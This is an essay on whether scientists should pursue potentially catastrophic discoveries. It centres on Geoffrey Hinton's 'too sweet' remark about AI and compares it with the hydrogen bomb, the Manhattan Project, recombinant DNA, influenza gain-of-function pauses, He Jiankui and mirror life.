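# Should scientists pursue discoveries that could be catastrophic? Hinton's "too sweet" remark and the case for careful people leading

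## What did Hinton mean by "the prospect of discovery is too sweet"?

The ethics of dangerous research concerns whether scientists should pursue discoveries that could cause a catastrophe, and what could justify doing so. Physicists faced this question when they built nuclear weapons, and biologists face it when they alter pathogens. People now dispute it in artificial intelligence (AI), because some of those who made the technology now think it could kill everyone. Geoffrey Hinton is the most prominent of them. In 2015, eight years before he became known for his warnings, a philosopher asked him why he did research that he expected governments to misuse. Hinton answered that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

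Hinton is a computer scientist, now professor emeritus at the University of Toronto, who spent his career on neural networks, which are programs made of many simple simulated neurons. In a 2023 radio interview, WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton*, he explained that each input to a neuron counts with a certain strength, and if the total is high enough the neuron "goes ping" and so becomes an input to others. The network learns what a handwritten seven looks like from examples, through small adjustments to those strengths until its answers are right, rather than from rules that someone has written. For decades such networks could do little more than read the digits on an envelope. Then computers became fast enough and data plentiful enough for much larger ones, an approach that researchers call deep learning. In 2012 Hinton and his students built AlexNet, which won the ImageNet image-recognition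 contest and, as Kommersant recounts in *«Крестный отец» ИИ считает его способным уничтожить человечество*, did much to start the present AI boom. He sold his company to Google for $44 million, worked there from 2013, and won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024.

The philosopher was Nick Bostrom, who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. His book *Superintelligence* argued that an AI much more capable than people could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and that humanity might cause its own extinction if it managed the development badly. He did not want the research to stop, and on the day he questioned Hinton he had told a hall of AI engineers that "it would be tragic if machine intelligence were never developed to its full capacity".

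### The exchange at the Royal Society

Khatchadourian (2015) recounts the conversation, which he overheard at a Royal Society conference in London, in *The Doomsday Invention*, his New Yorker profile of Bostrom. As the conference wound down, Hinton, who had given the keynote, told Bostrom and a group of researchers that he did not expect AI, meaning machines with general, human-like intelligence, for decades ("No sooner than 2070"). He added that he was "in the camp that is hopeless".

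Bostrom asked whether Hinton meant that AI would not be a cause for good. "I think political systems will use it to terrorize people," Hinton replied. He thought that agencies like the NSA, the American signals-intelligence service, were already trying to abuse similar technology. Bostrom asked why, then, he was doing the research. Hinton said he could offer "the usual arguments", but his real reason was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". He smiled awkwardly as he said it. The remark reminded Khatchadourian of Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who led the making of the atomic bomb and who spoke of going ahead with anything "technically sweet".

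Hinton was almost certainly deliberately echoing Oppenheimer. The Week's *Geoffrey Hinton*, which summarises a May 2023 New York Times interview, reports Hinton's recollection that he used to paraphrase Oppenheimer whenever people asked why he worked on something dangerous. His reply to Bostrom was therefore his regular answer rather than an offhand remark. This makes it better evidence that he meant it, but slightly worse evidence of his motives, since an often-repeated, borrowed line may describe them only roughly.

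Hinton never listed "the usual arguments", which he could have relied on in 2015 but didn't. They were most likely the two he gave in later years, that the benefits would be large and that others would have done the work anyway.

Hinton's biography mostly supports his admission. In the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, he traces his interest to a school friend who, when the boys were 16 or 17, told him how the brain might spread a memory over many places, as a hologram spreads an image. For most of his career he was trying to discover how the brain works, and he kept at it through years when hardly anyone believed that neural networks would succeed. Money is a poor explanation for that persistence, though a better one for his work after 2013, when he had a Google salary. Curiosity is also a more flattering motive to admit than money, so his one sentence to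 Bostrom should not be taken as a full account of his motives.

Hinton's qualms did affect where he worked and who paid him, but he kept working on AI. According to The Spectator's *Geoffrey Hinton, the ‘godfather of AI,’ on the dangers that lie ahead*, he loathed autonomous weapons and had earlier left a job in the United States over government funding of AI.

### The later statements

Hinton left Google in the spring of 2023, aged 75. Press accounts suggested that he had left to attack the company. He corrected them in a tweet, reproduced in Android Central's *The 'Godfather of AI' quits Google, fears where things are headed*, saying he had left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google". He was not renouncing the research. He told the New York Times that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would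 have", which was a different explanation for doing the research from the one he had given Bostrom. The newspaper also reported that he no longer used the Oppenheimer line.

Hinton kept some distance from his defence by calling it an "excuse", but over the next three years he dropped that reservation. In December 2025 he told Zhao (2025) that science might have waited decades without Newton or Einstein, whereas his own absence would have delayed AI by a week or two. In January 2026 he said on BBC Newsnight that "it would have been developed without me" and that he would make the same decisions again (The Indian Express, *‘They will wipe us out’*).

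Two terms make his defence more exact. *Replaceability* is the degree to which someone else would do the same work if a given person did not. The *counterfactual effect* of an act is the difference between what happens if a person acts and what would have happened otherwise. Hinton estimates that he was almost wholly replaceable and that his counterfactual effect was a fortnight at most. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Geoffrey Hinton vs. The End of the World* (2025) rates him higher and suggests that AI as we know it might not exist without him. Hinton is hardly a neutral judge, though his low estimate also gives up credit that most scientists would want. Even if the estimate is right, the excuse may still be unsound.

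He became more pessimistic about the technology itself, though less abruptly than the headlines of late 2026 implied. In 2023 he said on WNYC that it was "not unreasonable to say we'd be better off without this", and he compared AI with fossil fuels, which may not have been worth the risk either. But he denied then that anyone could stop it. In September 2026, Kommersant reports, he told The Times that governments should ban the development of superintelligence, AI that surpasses human intelligence, because scientists do not agree that anyone can build it safely. In October he joined 400 scientists who called for a global body to contain AI, as Constantin (2026) reported in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*. In November he told The Guardian that "it might be that we would have been better off never developing it".

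### Does he regret it?

Many reports have Hinton regretting his life's work. His own words rarely support them.

Reports of Hinton's regret began with the New York Times interview, in which the reporter wrote, without quoting him directly, that a part of him now regretted his life's work. The headline of Prakash's (2023) Fortune article, *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google*, repeated the regret but left out "part of him". Within days, Hinton told Computerworld, in an interview copied out by the blogger paserbyp (2023), that the Times reporter "tried very hard to get me to say I had regrets". He had eventually said he might have slight ones, but he did not think he had made any bad decisions. At about the same time, he told Ben Lazarus of The Spectator, "I don't really have regrets". According to the University of Toronto's *Humanity is at a turning point with AI*, he gave the same answer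 on the American television programme 60 Minutes, citing AI's potential benefits.

The pattern recurred after Newsnight, where Hinton said "it makes me very sad that I put my life into developing this stuff", now that it was extremely dangerous and people were not taking the danger seriously enough. NDTV, in *'Makes Me Very Sad'*, reported this as regret for the technology he had helped to create. The Indian Express wrote in its headline that he regretted his life's work, but reported further down that he did not regret his role. After the Guardian interview, TechRadar kept Hinton's hedge in its headline, *It might be that we would have been better off never developing*, while Tom's Guide dropped "it might be" and called its article *'We would have been better off never developing it'*.

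The confusion comes from using one word for two attitudes. A person can wish a technology did not exist and still think his own choices were reasonable given what he knew. Hinton is sad about the outcome but stands by his decisions, and he has held this position fairly consistently since 2023.

Hinton defended the decisions by telling Computerworld that research on neural networks was perfectly reasonable in the 1970s and 1980s, since nobody could really foresee the present stage. That defence does not cover 2015, when he told Bostrom what he expected political systems to do with AI, or the eight more years he then worked at Google.

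### How much did the distant date matter?

One reply on Hinton's behalf is that his qualm was weak because the danger seemed far off. In 2015 he estimated that human-like AI was at least 55 years away. He later remembered his estimate, in remarks quoted by TechPowerUp, as "30 to 50 years or even longer away", while the New Yorker editor Joshua Rothman, who profiled him in 2023, had the impression that it was perhaps a hundred years. Rothman summed up the attitude behind the estimate as seeing no reason to worry when there was plenty of time to solve the problem.

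The reply is a good one for one kind of danger. Hinton did see in 2015 that a superior machine might be beyond control. Minutes after the exchange with Bostrom, he told Khatchadourian, who had asked about it, that there was "not a good track record of less intelligent things controlling things of greater intelligence". But he thought the problem was far in the future, and that later researchers would have decades to work on *alignment*, or making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. He told The Spectator that he had "always kind of ignored the existential threat". PaLM, a Google language model that could explain why a joke was funny, changed his mind. By the time he left Google, he thought the threat might be close.

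The 2070 date does little to weaken Hinton's worry about misuse, the fear he voiced to Bostrom, because he described misuse as something that intelligence agencies such as the NSA were already attempting. In a 2025 podcast interview that The Singju Post transcribed, he said that some risks "were always very obvious" and gave autonomous weapons as an example. The risk he was slow to recognise was that machines would outsmart people soon.

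The expected benefits may have mattered more to Hinton. He told Lazarus that until very recently they had looked as if they were "going to be great". He could have judged that the research had a high *expected value*, which is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. He might have expected large gains in medicine and elsewhere and some abuse by governments, and thought extinction too improbable or too distant to weigh much. That would have been a respectable argument in 2015, but it was presumably one of the usual arguments, which he dismissed.

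### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The remark to Bostrom is a confession about one man. Three broader ideas lie close to it, and each needs its own evidence.

The *motive claim* is that the pull of discovery usually outweighs a researcher's ethical qualms. The *inevitability claim* is the forecast that, once a discovery is possible, someone in society will make it, no matter who abstains. The *careful-leader argument* is that safety-minded people should lead dangerous research, since someone will do it anyway.

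Hinton does not appear to have asserted the motive claim in any of these interviews. The closest is the Oppenheimer line he used to repeat, that when you see something "technically sweet", "you go ahead and do it". "You" might mean scientists in general, but it might as easily mean "I", as it often does in speech, and Hinton was using the line to explain himself. The other candidate is in an interview with Rogelberg (2026), *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame*. Hinton said there that researchers work on problems that hold their curiosity and have "little goals", such as getting a computer to recognise things in images, while short-term profit drives the owners of the companies. This is a general statement about curiosity, but it describes people who are not thinking about the consequences at all, so they have no qualms for curiosity to override. Hinton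 in 2015 had thought about the consequences and was pessimistic about them.

Even if the appeal of discovery does drive scientists, it does not follow that their research is inevitable. A *frontier lab*, a company that develops the most capable AI models, needs data centres full of specialised chips, which a government or an investor can withhold however eager the scientists are. Research could also be hard to stop for reasons other than curiosity. When Hinton explained on WNYC why nobody would stop AI, he cited competition between nations and the technology's usefulness in medicine and in weapons, not curiosity. He told Lazarus that there was no chance of a pause because China would not join one. A *moratorium*, an agreed halt to a kind of research, usually temporary or conditional, could fail for that reason even if every researcher involved was conscientious.

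Hinton's call for a ban in 2026 is in tension with this. He may think governments have become more willing to act, or he may be asking for something he does not expect to get. Either way, "it would have been developed without me" is about one scientist's contribution to past work, and it can be true even if governments acting together could still prevent superintelligence.

The careful-leader argument rests on the inevitability claim, but its defenders also have to show that careful people in the lead would make the outcome safer, that they would not bring the danger forward by much, and that they would stay careful. Some people were already reasoning this way in 2015. Google had bought DeepMind, a British AI company, which agreed to the sale on condition that nobody use its work for espionage or defence and that an ethics board oversee the research as it came closer to its goal. Anders Sandberg,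 a colleague of Bostrom's, told Khatchadourian that the institute was happy to see DeepMind among those most likely to succeed, because "they recognize there are some problems".

One can accept the inevitability claim and draw a different conclusion from it. Hinton thinks AI would have arrived without him, yet he left his company and now wants an independent authority, like the American drug regulator, to require evidence that a model does more good than harm before it is released. One can also believe that careful people should run dangerous projects and that governments could shut those projects down. The careful-leader argument does not need the motive claim and is weaker with it, because if the pull of discovery usually overcomes a researcher's scruples, it will usually overcome a careful leader's too.

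## Did curiosity override conscience in the making of nuclear weapons?

Oppenheimer testified in April 1954 that when people see something "technically sweet", they go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it only once they have made it work. Hinton used to repeat the first part of this remark. Oppenheimer was explaining why he had stopped opposing the hydrogen bomb, which physicists expected to be a hundred to a thousand times as powerful as the atomic bombs of 1945.

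Oppenheimer's sentence comes close to the motive claim, but he said it at a hearing about his loyalty, where it helped his defence. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that ran the American nuclear programme, had suspended his security clearance, partly on the charge that he had delayed the hydrogen bomb. Polenberg (2002) remarks in *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, his abridged edition of the transcript, that the lawyer who cross-examined him was insinuating that Oppenheimer had opposed the bomb out of sympathy with the Soviet Union rather than moral qualms. His opposition looked much less suspicious if it had ended as soon as the physics improved. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) also warns that historians who rely too heavily on the hearing make the scientists' positions look more fixed than they were, so the documents of 1949 are a better place to start.

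### The advice of October 1949

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Several American physicists, led by Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence, wanted to respond with an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb, which they called the "Super". The Atomic Energy Commission asked its General Advisory Committee, a panel of scientists and engineers that Oppenheimer chaired, whether to pursue it.

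Eight of the nine members of the Atomic Energy Commission's General Advisory Committee met at the end of October 1949, and none of them would endorse the effort to build a hydrogen bomb, though they thought it could probably be done. They gave a concerted attack on the problem "a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years" (General Advisory Committee, 1949). They objected that only the difficulty of delivery limited the bomb's power, and that using it would carry "the policy of exterminating civilian populations" much further than the atomic bomb had. They were not against nuclear weapons in general, and in the same report they asked the Commission to study how it could produce more fissile material and to work harder on atomic bombs for tactical use.

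The members disagreed about how binding the refusal should be and set out their views in two annexes. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, the president of Harvard, signed the majority annex. They wrote that the bomb "might become a weapon of genocide", that the danger to mankind wholly outweighed any military advantage, and that "a super bomb should never be produced". They argued that if the Russians built and used one, America could retaliate about as effectively with its atomic bombs, and that by holding back, America might set an example and put some limit on total war.

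Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, both Nobel laureates in physics, signed the minority annex. They called the bomb "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" and asked the President to tell the world that it was wrong "on fundamental ethical principles" to begin developing it. Their language was harsher than the majority's, but their commitment not to build the bomb was weaker. The majority wanted an unqualified commitment, while Fermi and Rabi wanted the United States to invite other nations to pledge not to build it, and were prepared to see it built if the Russians refused. They thought instruments could probably detect a test by anyone who broke the pledge. Fermi told the 1954 board that he had wanted "to outlaw the thing before it was born" and, failing that, to go ahead "with considerable regret".

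Oppenheimer's private view was softer than the annex he signed. Nine days earlier he had written to Conant that "it would be folly to oppose the exploration of this weapon". He worried that Congress and the military had seized on it as the answer to the Soviet bomb. Under cross-examination he said that by "never" he had meant that the world would be better with no hydrogen bombs in it. The letter, written more than four years before the hearing, partly supports this explanation, which otherwise sounds like a retreat. When he wrote it, he already accepted finding out whether the bomb was possible but opposed committing the country to it.

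### Why the opposition ended

A political decision overtook the committee's advice before advances in physics did. The Commission wrote, in a report printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, that it could not finally resolve the matter itself. On 31 January 1950 President Truman announced that the country would try to build the bomb. Oppenheimer testified that from then on the committee never questioned the basic decision and advised only on how to carry it out.

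The 1949 plan for that work looked less promising with each new calculation until the spring of 1951, when Teller had an idea that made the programme workable. In June Oppenheimer hosted a meeting where the physicists settled the programme, and he supported it without reservation. He told the board that the 1949 plan had been "a tortured thing", and that one could therefore argue against wanting the bomb even if one could have it. The 1951 programme, he said, "was technically so sweet that you could not argue about that". The military, political and "humane" problem of what to do with the bomb remained.

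At face value, this is a confession that an elegant idea had overcome an ethical objection, but Oppenheimer also gave the board an explanation that did not involve curiosity. He said that if the committee had known in 1949 what he knew by 1954, it would have found it "almost hopeless to keep this resource out of the enemy hands" and would have recommended going ahead at full steam. He had hoped that the Russians would be less likely to try for the bomb if America held back. The discovery of 1951 destroyed much of that hope, because a design that worked for one country would work for another.

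The two explanations are hard to tell apart in Oppenheimer's case because the design became attractive and threatening at the same moment. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, the wartime bomb laboratory in New Mexico, is a more useful case. In October 1949 Teller asked him to come back and work full-time on the Super. In testimony that Polenberg reprints, Bethe said that Teller's technical ideas impressed him, but he refused after a long conversation with the physicist Victor Weisskopf about what would be left of the world after a war with hydrogen bombs. He changed his mind in June 1950, when the Korean War broke out. The technical prospects were then poor, and he said he mainly hoped to prove that the bomb could not work, which would have been the best security for the United States. Both decisions therefore went against the technical appeal of the work. Once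 Teller's idea had made the bomb likely, Bethe wanted America to have it first.

Bethe should not get too much credit for joining the weapons programme to prove the weapon impossible. That aim also gave him a respectable reason to work on an absorbing problem, and his results would be useful to the programme either way. He told the board that his "inner troubles" had never left him and that he might have done the wrong thing. Still, the Korean War explains the timing of his return much better than curiosity does.

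Oppenheimer and Fermi's repeated changes of mind also count against a purely technical explanation. According to Galison and Bernstein, both men readily endorsed the Super during the war but opposed it on moral grounds in late 1945, just after the war ended. They supported work on it again from 1947, then turned against it once more in October 1949, just after the first Soviet test. No technical setback seems to explain either turn against it.

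### Did nobody oppose making the atomic bomb?

Oppenheimer backed his generalisation with the example of the atomic bomb. He did not think "anybody opposed making it", though there had been some debate about what to do with it afterwards. This is nearly right about the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb. Galison and Bernstein write that virtually no scientist challenged the bomb's development before the defeat of Germany.

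However, the scientists on the project had agreed to join it, so a survey of opinion inside the laboratory would have missed those who refused. Lise Meitner, the Austrian physicist who had helped to explain fission, the splitting of the uranium nucleus, declined an invitation because she wanted nothing to do with a bomb. Rabi would not move to Los Alamos, partly because he thought radar mattered more to the war, though he did some consulting there.

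Physicists first tried to slow the spread of the science before any bomb project existed. Early in 1939, soon after the discovery of fission, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard saw that if each splitting nucleus released more neutrons, a chain reaction might be possible, and perhaps a bomb. He asked other physicists not to publish such results so that Germany would not learn of them. Fermi thought scientists should ordinarily publish their discoveries, but with war approaching he joined what he later called "a voluntary censorship".

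Szilard's proposal to withhold fission results collapsed within months. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris was making the same measurements as Szilard and Fermi's group at Columbia University. Joliot-Curie replied that the proposal had come too late, since related American findings had already reached the press, and his group published that spring. The Columbia group then saw little point in holding back its own results. American journals began withholding fission papers in 1940, but by then physicists everywhere had known the essential fact for a year. Szilard had needed the consent of every capable laboratory, but he had no authority over any of them, and whoever published first would get the credit. Fermi said in 1954 that such information could be concealed "for a very limited time", but not forever.

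This was a failure of coordination, and we can learn little about curiosity from it. Szilard asked scientists to give up publication, and with it some of the credit, but he never asked them to stop their research. He also did not oppose the bomb at that stage. In the summer of 1939 he helped draft the letter in which Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that such a weapon might be possible. Szilard thought a German bomb would be the worst outcome, so he had a reason of conscience to do the research.

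Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist working in Liverpool, comes closer to being a counterexample. He later wrote that using his knowledge to make such a weapon was "abhorrent" to him (quoted in the Nuclear Museum's *Manhattan Project Spotlight*), but he did it anyway. In *Leaving the bomb project*, Rotblat (1985) wrote that he had convinced himself that only an Allied bomb and the threat of retaliation could stop the Germans from using theirs, and that he never envisaged that the Allies would use their own, even against Germany.

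Rotblat reached Los Alamos early in 1944. At a dinner there, General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, remarked that its true purpose was to restrain the Soviet Union. Shortly before his death in 2005, Rotblat told a writer for The New York Review of Books that the remark had shocked him but he had stayed on. He left because he learned late in 1944 that American intelligence had found no large-scale German bomb project. Security officials had a thick dossier that purported to show he was a spy, and they threatened to arrest him if he told his colleagues why he was leaving. He agreed to say that he wanted to be closer to his family in Europe. Holdren, in *Retrospective*, an obituary for the journal Science, calls him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds.

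Even Rotblat did not oppose making the bomb while he believed Germany might get one. He objected to continuing after that reason had gone. He warned in his article that he had left out personal matters of some importance, and he had been separated from his wife since the German invasion of Poland. His own explanation is convincing because the timing fits it so well, but conscience may not have been his only motive.

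The most organised dissent came in June 1945, a month before the first test of the bomb. James Franck, a physicist who had left Nazi Germany, chaired a committee at the project's Chicago laboratory whose members included Szilard. The committee's Franck Report urged the government not to use the bomb on Japan without warning, and proposed first demonstrating it to international observers in an uninhabited place. It argued that America could not keep its monopoly through secrecy, and that a surprise attack would start an arms race and ruin the chances of international control. Oppenheimer, Fermi, Lawrence and the physicist Arthur Compton, who were advising the government, answered that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war.

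The Franck committee debated how to use the bomb when it was almost finished, much as Oppenheimer said scientists argue about what to do with a discovery only after they have made it work. The Chicago laboratory had completed most of its share of the work by then, and its scientists probably had more time to think than their colleagues at Los Alamos, who were racing to prepare the test.

### Why the doubters stayed

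Rotblat wondered why the scientists who had joined mainly out of fear of Germany did not leave when he did. He discussed it with some of them before he announced his departure and with others long afterwards. In his article, he reports that "the most frequent reason given was pure and simple scientific curiosity". These scientists wanted to know whether the theoretical predictions would come true, and felt that debate about the bomb's use should wait until after the test. According to Underwood's *Joseph Rotblat* (2009), others thought the bomb would save many American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly, and some agreed that the work should have stopped but feared for their careers.

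This is the best evidence in the case for the claim about motive, and it comes from a man who had acted on his own scruples. But it is one man's recollection, forty years later, of conversations he did not count. Curiosity is also easier to admit than fear for one's career, especially to Rotblat, who gave up his own place on the project. And Rotblat was describing only the scientists with a social conscience, whom he considered a minority. He thought the majority had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let others decide how to use it. If he was right, curiosity did not override conscience for most of the scientists at Los Alamos, because they had no qualms about the work.

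Bethe's testimony agrees with this. He was "unhappy to admit" that he had paid little attention to the moral side during the war. He said he and his colleagues had "a job to do and a very hard one," and that they started to think about what the bomb meant only when it fell on Japan, or perhaps a little earlier. His admission is easier to believe because it does him no credit. The physicists were able to think about other kinds of consequences, since some of them had calculated whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere.

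Oppenheimer claimed to have had qualms at the time. When the lawyer asked whether moral scruples had troubled him during his years of work on the hydrogen bomb, he answered "of course", and said he had carried on because it was "a work of exploration". He also described "terrible" scruples about the dead of Hiroshima. Yet he had helped to choose the target, and he passed on the scientists' arguments against dropping the bomb without endorsing them. He explained this as obedience, saying that he had not been in a policy-making position and "would have done anything that I was asked to do" if he thought it technically feasible. He may have exaggerated his obedience, since he was speaking to a board that was judging his loyalty. But his account matches how he and his committee behaved after Truman's decision in 1950, when they stopped questioning the policy and helped to carry it out.

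Fear of a German bomb best explains why people joined the project. John Lansdale, an army security officer on the project, recalled the belief that "the nation which first obtained one would win the war". In 1954 he was still saying that the Germans had been far ahead, although American intelligence had found otherwise ten years earlier. Most of the scientists did not know how little the Germans had achieved, though hindsight can make their fear look like a pretext. Rotblat heard about the intelligence findings through James Chadwick, who led the British team, but few others at Los Alamos had such a source. Their staying through the winter of 1944 is therefore weak evidence that curiosity drove them.

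The weeks after Germany surrendered in May 1945 are a better test of whether curiosity overrode conscience. Everyone then knew that the original reason for building the bomb had gone, yet there is no record of anyone leaving on moral grounds, as Rotblat had. Curiosity must have been part of this, since the Trinity test was some ten weeks away and would show whether years of work had succeeded. But the war with Japan was still going on, and the project had, as Galison and Bernstein put it, acquired a larger momentum. Its leading scientists were already recommending more powerful bombs to keep the peace after the war, or to win the next one. The surviving testimony does not show which of these pressures would have been enough on its own to make people stay.

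On this evidence, the claim that curiosity overrode conscience is too strong. Curiosity probably kept some physicists at work after their original reason for building the bomb had disappeared, and Oppenheimer may have been right about himself. But the record contains no clear case of a scientist with serious moral objections who worked on the bomb for the sake of discovery without also believing that his country needed it or that the decision belonged to someone else. When the Commission asked its advisers about the hydrogen bomb in 1949, before any all-out effort had begun, all eight present advised against it. Their advice is weaker evidence of conscience than it seems, because the plan they reviewed was unattractive and Oppenheimer had changed his mind within two years.

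The evidence better supports the narrower claim that many of these scientists put off the moral question because their work was urgent and absorbing. By the time they took it up, the weapon was nearly ready and they had little say in what the government did with it.

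## Have scientists ever held back from research they could have done?

Biologists have several times stopped work that they wanted to do. Their record tests the motive claim better than the building of the atomic bomb does, because they were not at war and no general could decide for them. But a scientist who stops is a counterexample only if he wanted the result, had serious qualms about it and was free to continue. Scientists who stop because they lose their funding may have had no qualms.

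### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that caused tumours in rodents into a kind of bacterium that lives in the human gut. In 1971 the biologist Robert Pollack telephoned him to object. Berg consulted other colleagues and postponed the experiment.

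In July 1974 Berg and ten others published a letter asking scientists everywhere to defer the experiments the group considered most dangerous, roughly those that might make bacteria harder to treat or give them genes from tumour viruses. Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had done most to make the technique easy, both signed. The deferral lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and replaced it with rules that required stricter containment for experiments judged riskier and ruled out a few altogether. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued its own rules in June 1976 and began to relax them within a few years, as the feared hazards did not appear.

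Berg later maintained that everyone had observed the deferral. The best-known breach of the rules came in 1977, when a San Francisco group racing to clone the insulin gene used a piece of bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. By then Boyer had co-founded a company, Genentech, to make drugs with the technique.

Berg did put off an experiment he wanted to do because of a risk that nobody had demonstrated, which we would not expect from the motive claim. But he and his colleagues always meant to find conditions under which they could continue the research, and they found them quickly. Luis Campos, a historian of science at Rice University, also warns against giving conscience too much credit. In *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026), he says that Asilomar was "incredibly messy and human", with Nobel laureates on both sides, and that the participants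 did not start on guidelines until the lawyers brought up liability.

### The influenza pauses

In 2011 two groups, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, the animals researchers most often use to study human flu. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections. An American advisory board asked both groups to leave details out of their papers. Then, in January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause in such experiments. They extended the pause to a year, and none of them seems to have broken it. They ended it in January 2013, after several governments had decided how to oversee the research.

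They had stopped after the discovery, though, and two journals published the results during the pause. The signatories wrote that the research mattered for public health and that they needed time to explain its benefits. The qualms came mainly from other people. The episode is therefore weak evidence for or against the motive claim, since the researchers did not go against their consciences and, for the most part, conscience was not why they paused.

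The US government imposed the second pause in October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and flu at federal laboratories. It stopped new funding for *gain-of-function research* (experiments that give a pathogen new or stronger abilities) on influenza and the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. Scientists had campaigned for and against such a step, and their estimates of the chance that a laboratory would start a pandemic differed widely. The NIH soon exempted some projects. In 2016 it decided that the pause did not cover a grant that supported bat-coronavirus experiments in Wuhan, a decision critics still dispute. The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department introduced a special review for the riskiest proposals. By early 2019 its reviewers had approved new work by both Kawaoka and Fouchier.

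American policy has since become much stricter. In May 2025, a day before broader oversight rules were due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" and called for a new policy within 120 days, a deadline the White House missed. In July 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, the government put the creation of mirror organisms in the same category, for which it prohibits federal funding. Such a rule can stop much research without changing any researcher's mind, but it does not cover privately funded work.

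### He Jiankui

Heritable genome editing means changing the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that a child is born with the change and can pass it on. CRISPR, a cheap and fairly precise editing tool, made this practical in the 2010s. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit in Washington said it would be irresponsible to use edited embryos to start a pregnancy until the safety questions had been settled and society broadly agreed. They did not ask anyone to stop laboratory research on embryos, which continued.

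The restraint held for less than three years. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited in the hope of making them resistant to HIV. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and China later made the practice a crime.

He Jiankui does not appear to have had scruples about his experiment that ambition had to overcome. He had written his own ethical principles for embryo editing, and when he defended the experiment at a summit in Hong Kong, he said he was proud of it. Several American scientists knew of his plans. Some advised him against them, but none spoke out publicly.

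The other laboratories are better evidence about scientists in general. Many teams had the skills to attempt what He Jiankui did, and hardly any tried. Denis Rebrikov, a Russian biologist, said in 2019 that he wanted to edit embryos too, but he did not go ahead without official approval. Fear of punishment and ruined careers presumably expl
 some of this restraint, along with moral objections and the poor state of the technique. Restraint by nearly everyone was still not enough, because one team could act alone. Philosophers call this problem the *unilateralist's curse*.

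The summit's standard was also conditional, and the pressure on it is growing. In 2025 an American start-up, Preventive, announced it had raised about $30 million to study whether heritable editing could be made safe.

### How the makers of mirror cells changed their minds

The strongest counterexample to the motive claim is mirror life, because some of the scientists who gave up the research had been trying to create mirror life themselves.

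Many molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Life uses only one form of each of the main ones. Its proteins are made of left-handed amino acids, and its DNA is made of right-handed building blocks. A mirror organism would have all of these reversed. It could not evolve from existing life, so someone would have to build it. Nobody has, but Glickstein and colleagues at the research institute RAND estimate in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (2026) that scientists might manage it in ten to 30 years.

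Mirror molecules are useful as drugs because natural biology has difficulty recognising them or breaking them down, and the same property would make mirror bacteria dangerous. Immune systems and the viruses that kill bacteria both depend heavily on the shapes of molecules. A mirror bacterium that escaped might therefore infect people, animals and plants that could hardly defend themselves, and spread with few natural enemies.

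Chemists at Purdue University pointed this out in 1992, just after another team made the first mirror protein. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) quotes their advice that the "synthesisers of life" should consider the matter in detail "before getting started". Nobody took it up for a generation. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, told Ornes that the argument had seemed almost purely theoretical.

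In February 2019 about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists spent four days in Virginia choosing bold ideas for the US National Science Foundation to support. They settled on mirror bacteria. "Everybody—everybody—thought this was cool," recalled John Glass, a pioneer of synthetic cells at the J. Craig Venter Institute. None of them was an immunologist or infectious-disease specialist. The foundation then awarded researchers $4 million, by Ireland's account, to design, build and safely use mirror cells. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota was one of the four lead investigators. Chinese, German and European Union funders backed related work.

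The alarm came from outside the group. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a foundation that had been studying catastrophic biological risks, began funding the biosecurity research of Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, in 2019. Esvelt became worried about mirror life and raised it with Relman over dinner in February 2022, hoping to hear that he had missed something. Relman consulted ecologists, microbiologists and immunologists in the same hope, but none of them could reassure him. From late 2023 a larger group, including Adamala, asked experts to refute the hypothesis. Glass became worried in early 2024, after Relman and a colleague took him through the arguments. He told Ornes that the longer they talked, the more he "started feeling ill", because two decades of his own work might lead to a catastrophe.

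In December 2024 the group, by then 38 scientists from nine countries according to Tianjin University, published its warning in *Science* as *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), with a 299-page technical report. The scientists could not rule out that mirror organisms would cause lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. They recommended that nobody create mirror organisms, even ones engineered to depend on the laboratory, unless compelling evidence showed that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They asked funders not to support work to create them, and governments to consider controls on a few of the components that would bring scientists close to making one. They wanted no new restrictions on research on mirror molecules for medicine, or on most research on ordinary synthetic cells.

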